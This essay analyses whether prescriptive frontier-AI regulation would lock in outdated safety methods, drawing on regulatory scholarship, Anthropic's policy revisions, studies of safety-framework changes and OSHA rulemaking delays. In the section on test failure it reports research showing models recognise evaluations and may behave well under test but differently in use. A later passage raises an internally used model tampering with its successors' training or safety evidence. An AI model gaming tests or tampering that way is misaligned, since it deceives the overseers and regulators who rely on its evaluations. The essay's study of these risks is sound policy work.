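# Would prescriptive AI regulation lock in outdated safety techniques?

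## What the argument claims and the kinds of rule it is about

Prescriptive regulation names the method, design or test that a firm must use. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the American manual on laboratory biosafety, which specifies where handwashing sinks should go. Other kinds of rule set a result, require a plan or state a broad duty, and leave the firm more choice of method. Since 2023, lawmakers have had to choose among these kinds of rule for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) and the handful of companies that build it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

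Opponents of detailed rules for AI companies argue that such rules would make AI more dangerous. They say a law naming today's tests and safeguards would keep developers using them after researchers had found better ones, reward paperwork, and slow the search for improvements. This differs from the usual business objection that a safety rule costs more than the safety is worth. Anthropic has warned of "locking the industry in". Scholars of regulation use the term "ossification" when rules stay fixed after the knowledge behind them has moved on, because the rules are slow or hard to change. The feared result is lock-in, in which firms keep using an inferior safety method because a rule requires it or counts no other method toward compliance.

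The methods in question are new. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as give a novice working instructions for growing a pathogen. Testers have to draw the ability out by rewording the request, giving the model tools or training it further, and the score depends heavily on how well they do this. A mitigation is a safeguard, such as training the model to refuse, screening questions and answers with a second model, removing hazardous material from the training data, or reading usage logs for signs of misuse. A safety framework is the company's published policy linking tests to safeguards. According to Schuett and colleagues, the early frameworks named the capabilities that would call for extra protection, set out those protections, and committed the company to test for the capabilities and to pause if it could not put the protections in place. At a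 summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to adopt such policies.

### One aim, four rules

Suppose a legislature wants to keep AI models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A prescriptive rule might require developers, before releasing a model, to test it on a specified set of virology questions and to train it to refuse dangerous requests using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that steers a model by the preferences of human raters. Compliance would then depend on whether the developer took these steps, which its records could show.

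A performance-based rule sets a measurable result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, it might require that expert testers who spend a week with the model get usable weapon instructions in no more than one in a thousand attempts. That number is invented, and nobody knows the right one. The developer could meet the limit by filtering, retraining, or using a technique that does not exist yet.

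A management-based rule requires an AI developer to write, follow and review its own risk plan. The developer would have to state how its model could help someone build a weapon, which tests would reveal this, how it will respond to the results and when it will review the plan. It would probably also have to let auditors inspect the plan.

A principles-based rule states a duty and leaves its meaning to case-by-case judgment. For example, a rule might require developers to keep the risk that their models contribute to a biological weapon at an acceptable level. The regulator, or later a court, would decide what level is acceptable.

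These styles correspond closely to a grid in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 report on hazardous industries by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. The grid classifies rules by whether they require a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. Prescriptive rules require a means of addressing one contributor, while performance-based rules set an end for one. Management-based rules require a means, planning, of addressing the whole problem. General duties set an end for the whole problem, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gives the example "Keep workplace free from recognized hazards".

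These kinds of rule are distinct on paper but overlap in practice. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes an American court that remarked in 1988 on how little difference there is between requiring that drivers can see in the dark and requiring headlights. The performance-based rule on weapon instructions has the same weakness. Once a regulator has fixed which testers count, which prompts they use and how many hours they get, the required "result" is to pass a specific test.

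Writers don't always use these terms in the same way. Management-based rules are sometimes called "performance-based", according to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017). Schuett and colleagues place both types in a broad principle-based category because both are less specific than a rule that names a behaviour. A politician who attacks a bill as prescriptive may therefore be attacking one that mostly requires the company to write a plan.

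### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the case against prescriptive AI rules has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Safety methods improve faster than governments revise rules. To check this one needs dates: when developers adopted and dropped each method, and how long comparable rules took to amend. A large literature on slow rulemaking supports the half about governments. The premise would fail if the core methods turned out to stay put for a decade, or if an agency could update a technical annex in a few months.

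2. The rules name methods. Reading the legal text settles most of this. A statute that only requires a published plan does not fit the premise, whatever its opponents call it. The harder cases are statutes that state a broad duty while a technical standard underneath supplies the test. In the European Union, firms that follow a standard from an officially appointed body enjoy a legal presumption that they comply, so a nominally voluntary method can become the one everybody uses.

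3. Firms follow the rule instead of their own judgment. Telling evidence would be a developer that dropped its extra tests once the required ones came into force, or engineers who knew of a better method and left it alone because the regulator gave no credit for it. Firms that routinely go beyond the legal minimum count against the premise.

4. Money and staff leave safety research. Here one would want budgets and headcounts from before and after a rule. If the people filling in the forms used to do alignment or testing research, the premise gains support. If they are new hires, paid for out of the product budget, the rule has increased spending on safety, though perhaps not on the most useful kind.

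5. So safety ends up worse than it would have been under looser rules. This is a comparison, and only a comparison can establish it: similar firms, or the same industry in two countries, under tighter and looser rules, with accidents or measured weaknesses as the yardstick.

The speed of AI research proves little on its own, though it accounts for much of the argument's appeal. A rule can lag five years behind the research and do no damage if firms treat it as a minimum. The conclusion also depends on what developers would do without the rule. Schuett and colleagues expect market incentives to push developers towards underinvesting in safety. If so, even an outdated requirement may improve safety at the weakest firms by more than it holds back the best.

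### Blocking, diversion and false assurance

An outdated rule can do harm by blocking a better method, either by barring it or by giving it no credit. Few legislators would ban a safety technique on purpose, so blocking tends to be a side effect. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) discusses a ban on racial variables in AI systems. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which correlate with race, and the ban may stop developers from finding and fixing the problem. RLHF could become a similar case. By 2024, as Schuett and colleagues noted, some research suggested that intervening directly on a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might be a better way to make it refuse. A licensing scheme that credited only RLHF would hold that work back without prohibiting it. So would a scheme that required official approval for every large training run,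 since safety experiments need training runs too.

Diversion is the harm an outdated rule does by using up money and staff. If every new model gets full marks on the virology questions in a statute, the test no longer separates a risky model from a very risky one. The developer must still run the test, document it and defend the paperwork, and the biologists who do this have less time to design a harder test.

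False assurance arises when developers, their customers or the regulator mistake passing the rule's test for being safe. Box-ticking, the habit of meeting the letter of a requirement without judging whether the system is safe, encourages this mistake. At the extreme, firms game the test outright. Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars met emission limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Volkswagen was gaming a numerical limit, which shows that performance-based rules can be gamed too.

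How much harm an outdated rule does depends on whether it sets a minimum level of protection or permits only its own method. In a simplified model with protection on a single scale, a developer would choose protection *v* by itself, and the rule's old method gives a lower level, *m*. If the rule permits only that method, protection falls to *m*, a loss of *v* − *m*. If the rule sets a minimum, the developer keeps its better method and loses only *d*, the amount that compliance diverts from protection. Protection is then *v* − *d*, or *m* if that is higher. The loss under a minimum is therefore the smaller of *d* and *v* − *m*, so it cannot exceed the loss when only the old method is permitted, and it is much smaller when compliance diverts little. For a careless developer whose *v* is below *m*, either kind of rule raises protection.

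This result fails if passing the test gives a developer false assurance. A developer that takes the pass as proof of safety will let *v* fall towards the minimum, *m*, which then works as a ceiling. The opponents' case against minimum standards therefore depends mostly on how firms behave after they pass.

### What prescriptive rules do well

Schuett and colleagues give a fair comparison of prescriptive and flexible rules, one that doesn't assume only the flexible ones will work as intended. Specific rules let developers find out what the law allows before they act, so they can make long-term investments with more certainty. Enforcement is cheap because an inspector checks conduct against a text and rarely has to defend a contestable judgment. Specific rules also treat all firms the same, at least formally, whereas a broad principle leaves room for bias or arbitrariness. Responsibility is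 clearer too. If everyone follows the rule and the disaster happens anyway, the people who wrote the rule have to answer for it. Under a principle, part of that responsibility moves to the firms, and some of it may end up with no one.

Another advantage of prescriptive rules is that they are slow to change, which the ossification argument treats as a flaw. A test written into law stays there until somebody amends it in public, whereas a company can quickly loosen a threshold in its own safety plan, and a regulator can relax its reading of "acceptable" without announcing it. When competition pushes developers to release sooner, a safeguard that is slow to change is better protected. Any assessment of prescriptive rules therefore has to weigh the harm from outdated tests against the harm from good tests being quietly dropped.

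*A System for Effective Rule Design*, The Regulatory Review's summary of Coglianese's work, says prescriptive rules are suitable where a risk is common to the regulated firms and fairly stable. Frontier AI meets the first condition but not the second. The few developers build similar products, and the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon is much the same for all of them, but it is not stable. Moving to results-based rules does not remove the difficulty. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, cautions that decision makers need to look closely at how they will enforce any alternative and at its unintended consequences.

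### Leashes instead of guardrails

Coglianese and Crum, a law professor and a computer scientist, argue against prescriptive rules as the main tool for regulating AI. They say regulation works by generalising, which requires a fairly stable class of products that cause harm in reasonably well-understood ways. In their view, AI is too varied for this, since the same technology steers cars, screens job applicants and recommends videos, and the models keep changing. A regulator who tries to specify designs, or even uniform performance tests, will usually know less than the firms, and the rules will soon be out of date.

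They want the law to require each firm to keep its systems on a "leash", meaning a documented cycle in which the firm identifies possible harms, acts on them, checks the results and revises the plan. The law could also require specific practices such as red-teaming, where people attack a system to find its faults, and give outside auditors access to the records.

Coglianese and Crum cite evidence from other industries that such rules work. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required firms to plan for pollution prevention, and foodborne illness declined after regulators required food-safety plans. These results are encouraging, but researchers could see whether the plans worked because pollution and illness are frequent enough to count. Nobody can count averted biological attacks, so a frontier developer's plan could be worthless for years before anyone noticed.

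The argument from variety is strong against a single rulebook for all of AI but much weaker against a rule on one danger from a few similar companies. Coglianese and Crum accept targeted prescriptive rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to offer crisis line details to a user who asks how to harm themselves. The National Academies observe that regulators in other fields tend to combine required management systems with rules on specific sources of risk.

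They also acknowledge how their own approach typically fails. Without continuing oversight, firms "go through the motions" of producing the required plans. A management-based rule can therefore create the same false assurance as an obsolete test, and the problem may be harder to spot because a plan written only for form's sake looks much like a serious one.

Some critics want the law to rely less on pre-release tests. Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that a regulator who certifies a model on its capabilities would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that did not exist at the time of the test. He would keep testing as a baseline and build the law around continuous, independent assessment of systems in use, together with responsibility for harm. Stoica is a computer scientist at Berkeley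 and executive chairman of Arena, a company that ranks AI models, so he has a commercial interest in evaluation. His objection to one-off certificates is sound. For biological weapons, though, the harm observed in use might be an epidemic, and no developer could pay for the damage, so regulators have to act largely beforehand, using whatever imperfect tests are available.

### Choosing how specific to be

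Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, think the choice between rules and principles is badly posed, because specificity is a matter of degree, can differ between requirements in the same law, and can change over time. In their framework, policymakers consider each requirement separately and decide two things.

The first question is how specific, at most, the requirement should be. The answer depends on how well anyone understands the risk, whether it is clear which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far the firms' incentives match the public interest. The second is whether the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary standards should fill in the detail. That depends on who has the expertise and information, how often the text will need revision and how laborious revision is for each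 body, whose incentives fit the purpose, and whether the higher body can supervise the lower one. Much of the underlying comparison comes from a 2018 research paper for the UK government by Christopher Decker, which has a longer list of factors that includes the degree of innovation in the sector and the firms' aversion to risk.

The paper then applies the framework to nine safety practices that the British government published before its 2023 AI summit. It describes the framework as a coarse tool and many of the exact placements as uncertain.

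| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Abstract: experts disagree on thresholds and safeguards | Developers, with regulators overseeing their policies |
| Capability evaluations and red-teaming | Abstract: no best practice yet | Developers, who know best how to draw out their own models' abilities |
| Reporting to government and public | Quite specific: the categories of information are fairly clear | Regulators |
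| Security, including theft of models | Middle of the range | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulators for software; standards bodies and developers for the rest |
| Labels on AI-generated material | Rather specific where older standards carry over | Standards bodies, drawing on developers' expertise |
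| Research on AI risks | Mostly abstract: little agreement on priorities | Government institutes outline areas; researchers choose methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Abstract: the best techniques will change | Standards bodies set objectives and leave out techniques |
| Control of training data | Abstract: the dangers in datasets are poorly understood | Developers, under high-level principles |

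Schuett and colleagues would keep requirements abstract for the practices that bear most directly on biological weapons (frameworks, evaluations, misuse prevention, data control). The requirements they would already write as rules mainly concern disclosure, software flaws and labelling. On their account, then, the requirements that are easiest to prescribe do the least to stop the worst outcome directly, although mandatory reporting lets outsiders see what a developer has not done.

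They recommend starting with high-level principles, having regulators and independent third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. A developer might, for example, have to submit a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. As best practices emerge and regulators learn, the regime should become more rule-based. Close supervision is essential to this approach, so the paper does not support light regulation.

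The advice rests on seven assumptions, which they letter A to G:

- (A) The risks are poorly understood and changing fast.
- (B) Many safety practices are immature.
- (C) Developers are the best placed to invent better ones.
- (D) Developers' incentives diverge from the public interest.
- (E) Regulators lack expertise and information.
- (F) Regulators can nonetheless judge a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules.
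- (G) Frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

If one or more of these assumptions is doubtful, Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better. Lawmakers could then list permitted training procedures or forbidden capabilities, or cap the computing power developers may use to train a model. The reason is easy to see for some of the assumptions. If the risks are well understood and good practices exist (contrary to A and B), lawmakers can write those practices down. If university researchers are as able as the companies to invent safeguards (contrary to C), tying the companies to a set method does less harm. If smaller firms reach the frontier (contrary to G), certainty becomes more valuable.

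It does not follow for all of them. If developers' incentives match the public interest, contrary to D, the framework's questions point to looser requirements. Even if D holds, the framework leaves unclear whether D supports principles or rules, because a company that cannot be trusted to interpret a principle may also game a rule. The failure of F would be the most damaging. If regulators cannot tell a good safety case from a bad one, principles under close oversight amount to self-regulation with added paperwork, and a crude test that a junior inspector can verify becomes more attractive.

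B has had the most time to go out of date. Schuett and colleagues wrote when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were the frontier models, and they described testing models for dangerous capabilities as more art than science. Their framework supports writing testing practice into rules if it has settled since then, and holding off if developers have kept replacing one method with another.

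## How frontier AI safety methods changed from 2023 to 2026

A detailed law on frontier AI passed in mid-2023 would probably have copied what the leading companies were doing at the time: training models on human preferences, paying people to attack them by hand, scoring them on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, checking whether they could copy themselves and survive on the internet, and filtering their answers. By late 2026, most of that list would have needed rewriting.

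In 2023, the standards bodies ISO and IEC published two standards on managing AI that quickly became dated. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says both mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for a limited task, because their drafters did most of the work before general-purpose models became widespread.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a safety framework published in September 2023, is a closer match to the imaginary law. It was voluntary, but parts of it were as prescriptive as a regulation might be. Staff had to run evaluations every three months, use 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities, and keep a sixfold buffer between current models and the level the company considered dangerous. Anthropic dropped or loosened all three requirements thirteen months later.

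Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the company's reasons for the changes in its changelog. The three-month testing schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods. Specific methods could become outdated as research advanced, and a fixed list of tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. The most accurate tests changed so often that asking the Board to approve them in advance was impractical.

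This is good evidence that fixed tests can divert effort from better tests, because Anthropic was complaining about a rule it had written itself. But this is one company's account, and a company that wants room to judge its own models has a motive to find fixed tests unhelpful.

### What happened to each method

Preference training has lasted best, though a law might well have described it wrongly. RLHF depends on human raters, but in December 2022 Anthropic published a variant called constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the rating by checking answers against written principles. A 2023 statute requiring human raters would have been out of date when it passed. Anthropic also no longer puts forward preference training as its safeguard. In February 2026, it listed its protections against biological misuse as classifiers, access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders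 who find a way past the safeguards), threat intelligence and security controls.

Filters became more important. A 2023 rule might have required a classifier, a second model that screens text, only for answers. In its announcement of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says it built classifiers for both questions and answers to meet its own standard for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It switched on the whole set of protections in May 2025, and some other companies have added similar filters. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as" the first ones but leaves the details free to change. This works as a small equivalence clause, which accepts another method if it is at least as safe.

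Automated red-teaming appears to have overtaken manual red-teaming in October 2026. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) with an internal method at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty. It was only moderately confident of success and set a deadline of January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports that the system beat the human participants in 23 of 24 tests, within 48 hours. Anthropic evaluated its own system, and the comparison covers only its biological weapons classifiers. Even so, a law that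 required a set number of hours of human red-teaming would now make developers pay for what looks like the weaker method.

Anthropic has repeatedly changed which abilities it tests for when assessing model autonomy. Its 2023 policy tied stricter safeguards to "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and keep going without human help. In October 2024 the company made this ability a trigger only for further testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for the stricter safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, which it split in two in March 2025. By February 2026 it was asking whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists another update. If Anthropic's later judgment is right,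 a law built on the 2023 test would have triggered stricter safeguards too early and then left regulators testing for the wrong abilities.

### Two ways a test stops working

A test saturates when models score so high that the score no longer distinguishes them. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, shows how fast this can happen, although it measures ability and not safety. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised Tier 4 in September 2026. A regulator who had picked one of the hardest benchmarks available would have needed a new one after fourteen months.

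Quick tests of biological knowledge, such as multiple-choice quizzes, have also become less useful. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer use the scores to argue that the risk was low. It also couldn't use them to argue that the risk was high, because knowing the answers is different from being able to help somebody grow a pathogen. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

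The effect of a saturated test depends on how the law uses it. If developers could skip some safeguards whenever their model failed the test, saturation would end the exemption and everyone would have to install the safeguards, which would be expensive but would not make anyone less safe. If the law required a low score for release, saturation would amount to a ban on new models, and the legislature would face heavy pressure to scrap the test before it had a replacement.

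Tests can also fail because a model that recognises a test can behave well in it and differently in use, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) measured how well models recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues gathered 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models, scored 0.83. Human judges scored 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. That is a problem because much of the concern about autonomy is about agents.

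Models have improved a great deal since then. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its safety argument that its models may notice tests more often than the company believes. In its February policy, the company had already declined to guarantee the safety of a technology that might learn to detect and manipulate testing.

Scores show when a test is saturated, but not when a model passed because it recognized the test. Such a model gets the same score as a safe one, which falsely reassures both the developer and the regulator. Writing the test into law could make this worse, because a published test that stays the same for years is likely to end up in the training data, along with articles discussing it.

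### What lasted

General safety methods have changed much less than specific tests. Developers still look for dangerous capabilities, attack their own safeguards to test them, and protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Ziosi and colleagues found many unsolved problems in managing frontier AI risk, but could still group them under the stages of a general risk management standard from 2018: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five principles for possible legislation. The first two were risk assessment and testing with audits, both familiar ideas in 2023.

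Named tests have therefore been replaced quickly, while general practices have changed slowly. A 2023 law that required only general practices would have needed little amendment, but it would also have constrained developers very little, because they could have met a duty to "test before release" with a test that every model passes.

Even that broad duty is becoming outdated, because it assumes that the danger starts at release. Anthropic's risk reports now cover some models that it uses only internally, including all those it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A model doing that work could tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety, even if it is never released.

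### How often developers rewrite their frameworks

Safety frameworks provide a dated record of these changes. The most thorough study of that record is *Silent Revision* (2026), by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. It lists the dates of every public version Zhu could retrieve from twelve developers, so the average gap between versions is easy to calculate.

| Developer | Labelled versions | First and latest | Average gap |
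|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 5, counting two drafts | February 2025, June 2026 | 126 days |
| Anthropic | 9 | September 2023, July 2026 | 128 days |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | May 2024, April 2026 | 233 days |
| OpenAI | 2 | December 2023, April 2025 | 484 days |

The averages can mislead because revisions vary in timing and size. Anthropic took 392 days to produce its first revision and 27 days for each of two in the spring of 2026, but the recent ones are small. Zhu found that 56 of 61 commitments stayed the same from version 3.0 to 3.1. If only the major versions count (1.0, 2.0 and 3.0), Anthropic's average gap is about 444 days, not far from OpenAI's. A regulator that could amend a technical annex once a year would roughly have kept up with the major versions.

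Named benchmarks have a poor record. In December 2025, xAI's framework required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. By June 2026, the company had replaced this threshold with a general statement about acceptable risk, and Zhu found no published explanation. xAI may have learned that MASK was a poor guide, or it may equally have wanted a criterion that nobody could show it had failed.

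### What the revisions did to the promises

Zhu tried to measure how much of this change a reader could detect from the companies' own explanations. Of the 43 framework files in his corpus, nine are replacements that a company uploaded without changing the version label. Most of these made only minor corrections, such as fixing typos. But Meta's March 2025 replacement narrowed the scope of its whole framework from models that match or exceed the current frontier to only those that exceed it.

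Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each one, or moved it to another document. A commitment was any statement in which a company undertook to do something, whether the wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who was responsible, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result.

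For each material change, he then asked what someone would learn from the company's changelog or announcement alone. Under the strict standard, a change is "silent" unless that reader would know that this commitment had changed and in which direction. Under the lenient standard, a change is not silent if the company mentioned the right group of commitments.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with such an account (xAI published none for its four). Those eight contain 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent under the strict standard and 30% under the lenient one. The difference, about a third of the changes, consists of cases where the company mentioned the area that had changed but didn't state the change. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It removed the number and the dates, and announced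 that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Under the strict standard, companies made 70% of these changes silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore seem to have mentioned the area of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but less often made the direction of the change clear.

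The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With these included, weakenings, removals and relocations make up just under half of all material changes. Zhu also coded changes that partly strengthened and partly weakened a commitment as weakenings. Excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% figure to 70%.

The coding also has weaknesses. Claude, an AI model, helped with the first pass. Zhu checked the disputed and uncertain cases himself and tested the coding with further runs of Claude models, but no second person coded anything independently. Two of those models agreed well with him on whether and how a commitment had changed, but their agreement with him on whether the company had announced the change fully, partly or not at all fell below the usual minimum. Rechecking the disputed cases moved the lenient figure from 53% to 30% but the strict one only from 67% to 64%,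 so the strict figure is more reliable.

Two Anthropic revisions supply 42% of the 392 changes, and Anthropic's models helped grade the changes. Without Anthropic, the weakening share falls to 67%, so the direction of the finding does not depend on the company. The silent share excludes five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, and including them would have lowered the share. Nobody has run the same count on another industry's safety documents, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusual.

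Of the roughly 480 material framework changes in the study, 65 concern how a developer runs its evaluations and another 103 concern safeguards and security, which together make up about a third. The rest deal with thresholds, scope, disclosure, outside involvement, consequences and internal governance. Developers can change a threshold in response to new science, but many of these changes alter what a company owes to others. Opponents of prescriptive rules therefore overstate their case when they cite the rapid revision of frameworks as proof that safety methods change quickly.

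In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from established risk management. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%. They found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification, and warned that without changelogs, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible adaptation or a retreat. This distinction matters more now that California and the European Union have given such documents legal weight.

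### The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows both kinds of change. Its predecessor, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following those industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

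Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic has yet to match them. The company must now also publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, which it grades in public. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has heavily redacted it.

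The company also stopped listing the controls that future, more capable models would need, because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk, which is close to asking for a safety case.

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did little to persuade governments or competitors to act. Second, US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for the highest levels. RAND, a research institute, had judged that security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but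 thought this would defeat the purpose. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*). Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from hard commitments to upset people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

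Semafor gave the less favorable reading in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Stelling and colleagues had raised a more careful objection two months before the rewrite, warning that standards can fall across the industry when companies measure their risk against their competitors'. Version 3.0 permits such comparisons, but if one plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

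Zhu's count of 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 supports the critics on the direction of the change. Of these, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic usually publishes a redline, but it did not for this revision, the largest. In its long explanation, it never mentioned, for example, dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

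One way to tell a better method from a weaker promise is to ask whether a change affects how the developer detects a danger or what it must do afterwards. Requiring a convincing argument instead of a fixed list of controls is plausibly a better method, at least if someone competent judges the argument. Removing the duty to pause changes the promise, and no advance in testing had made pausing obsolete. Anthropic would answer that the method and the promise are connected, because a trigger is of little use when nobody can tell whether a model has set it off. But the company had already faced that problem under the old policy and handled it by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which it could have continued to do.

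Because the 2025 text was a voluntary policy, Anthropic could drop the pause and the rigid lists at the same time. If it had been a statute, the company would have had to keep both until the legislature separated them.

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presented the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and called for legislation that would apply to everyone.

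## How long governments take to write and revise technical rules

Anthropic has released a new major version of its safety framework about every 15 months. American agencies usually take far longer to write a technical rule that is expensive or contested. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, examined the 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued from 1981 to 2010. The standards took an average of seven years and nine months. The quickest took 15 months, and a standard for scaffolds on building sites took 19 years.

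The Washington Times (2012) reported that OSHA's rulemaking process took about 50% longer on average than that of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. Estimates of how long a typical federal rule takes depend heavily on which rules one counts and when one starts measuring, and scholars have argued about both.

### Where the time goes

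Most federal rules follow the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and publishes a final rule. People whom the rule harms can then ask a court to overturn it. Later statutes, presidential orders and court decisions have added many requirements, many of which the agency must meet before it publishes the proposal.

OSHA usually starts by announcing that it is considering a standard. Staff meet employers and workers' groups, estimate the risk, and work out whether each affected industry can install the necessary controls and afford them. For this they visit workplaces, but generally only those whose owners agree. Designing an industry survey and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes at least a year. Consulting a panel of small businesses, which the law requires for some rules, adds about eight months. The budget office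 then reviews the draft, including its costs and benefits. On average, OSHA took about 54 of the 93 months to publish a proposal. Comments, public hearings, revision and a second White House review took up the other 39.

Courts lengthen the process even for rules nobody challenges, because agencies prepare for a lawsuit. Judges hold OSHA to a stricter standard of evidence than they do most agencies, and in 1980 the Supreme Court threw out OSHA's benzene limit because the agency had not first found that existing exposures posed a significant risk. OSHA's quickest standard, which took 15 months, set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. In 1992 an appeals court struck it down, partly because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. OSHA officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards again. If an AI regulator's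 statute demanded separate proof for each test, a court could similarly strike down a rule that updated a whole set of tests at once.

Some of the delay comes from rules waiting while an agency works on something else. The political appointees who run OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, typically stay about three years, and new ones tend to change the priorities. In the late 1990s, OSHA put nearly 50 full-time staff on a rule about strain injuries, compared with about five for a typical new standard, while other standards waited. It finished the rule a year after proposing it, but Congress then cancelled it.

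### The dispute over ossification

*Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (McGarity, 1992) is the standard account of the problem. McGarity, a law professor, argued that rulemaking had become rigid and burdensome since the mid-1970s. He blamed Congress and the White House for adding analyses and reviews, and most of all he blamed the courts for taking a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning. As a result, he argued, agencies regulated late or not at all, dropped proposals, and turned to less open ways of making policy.

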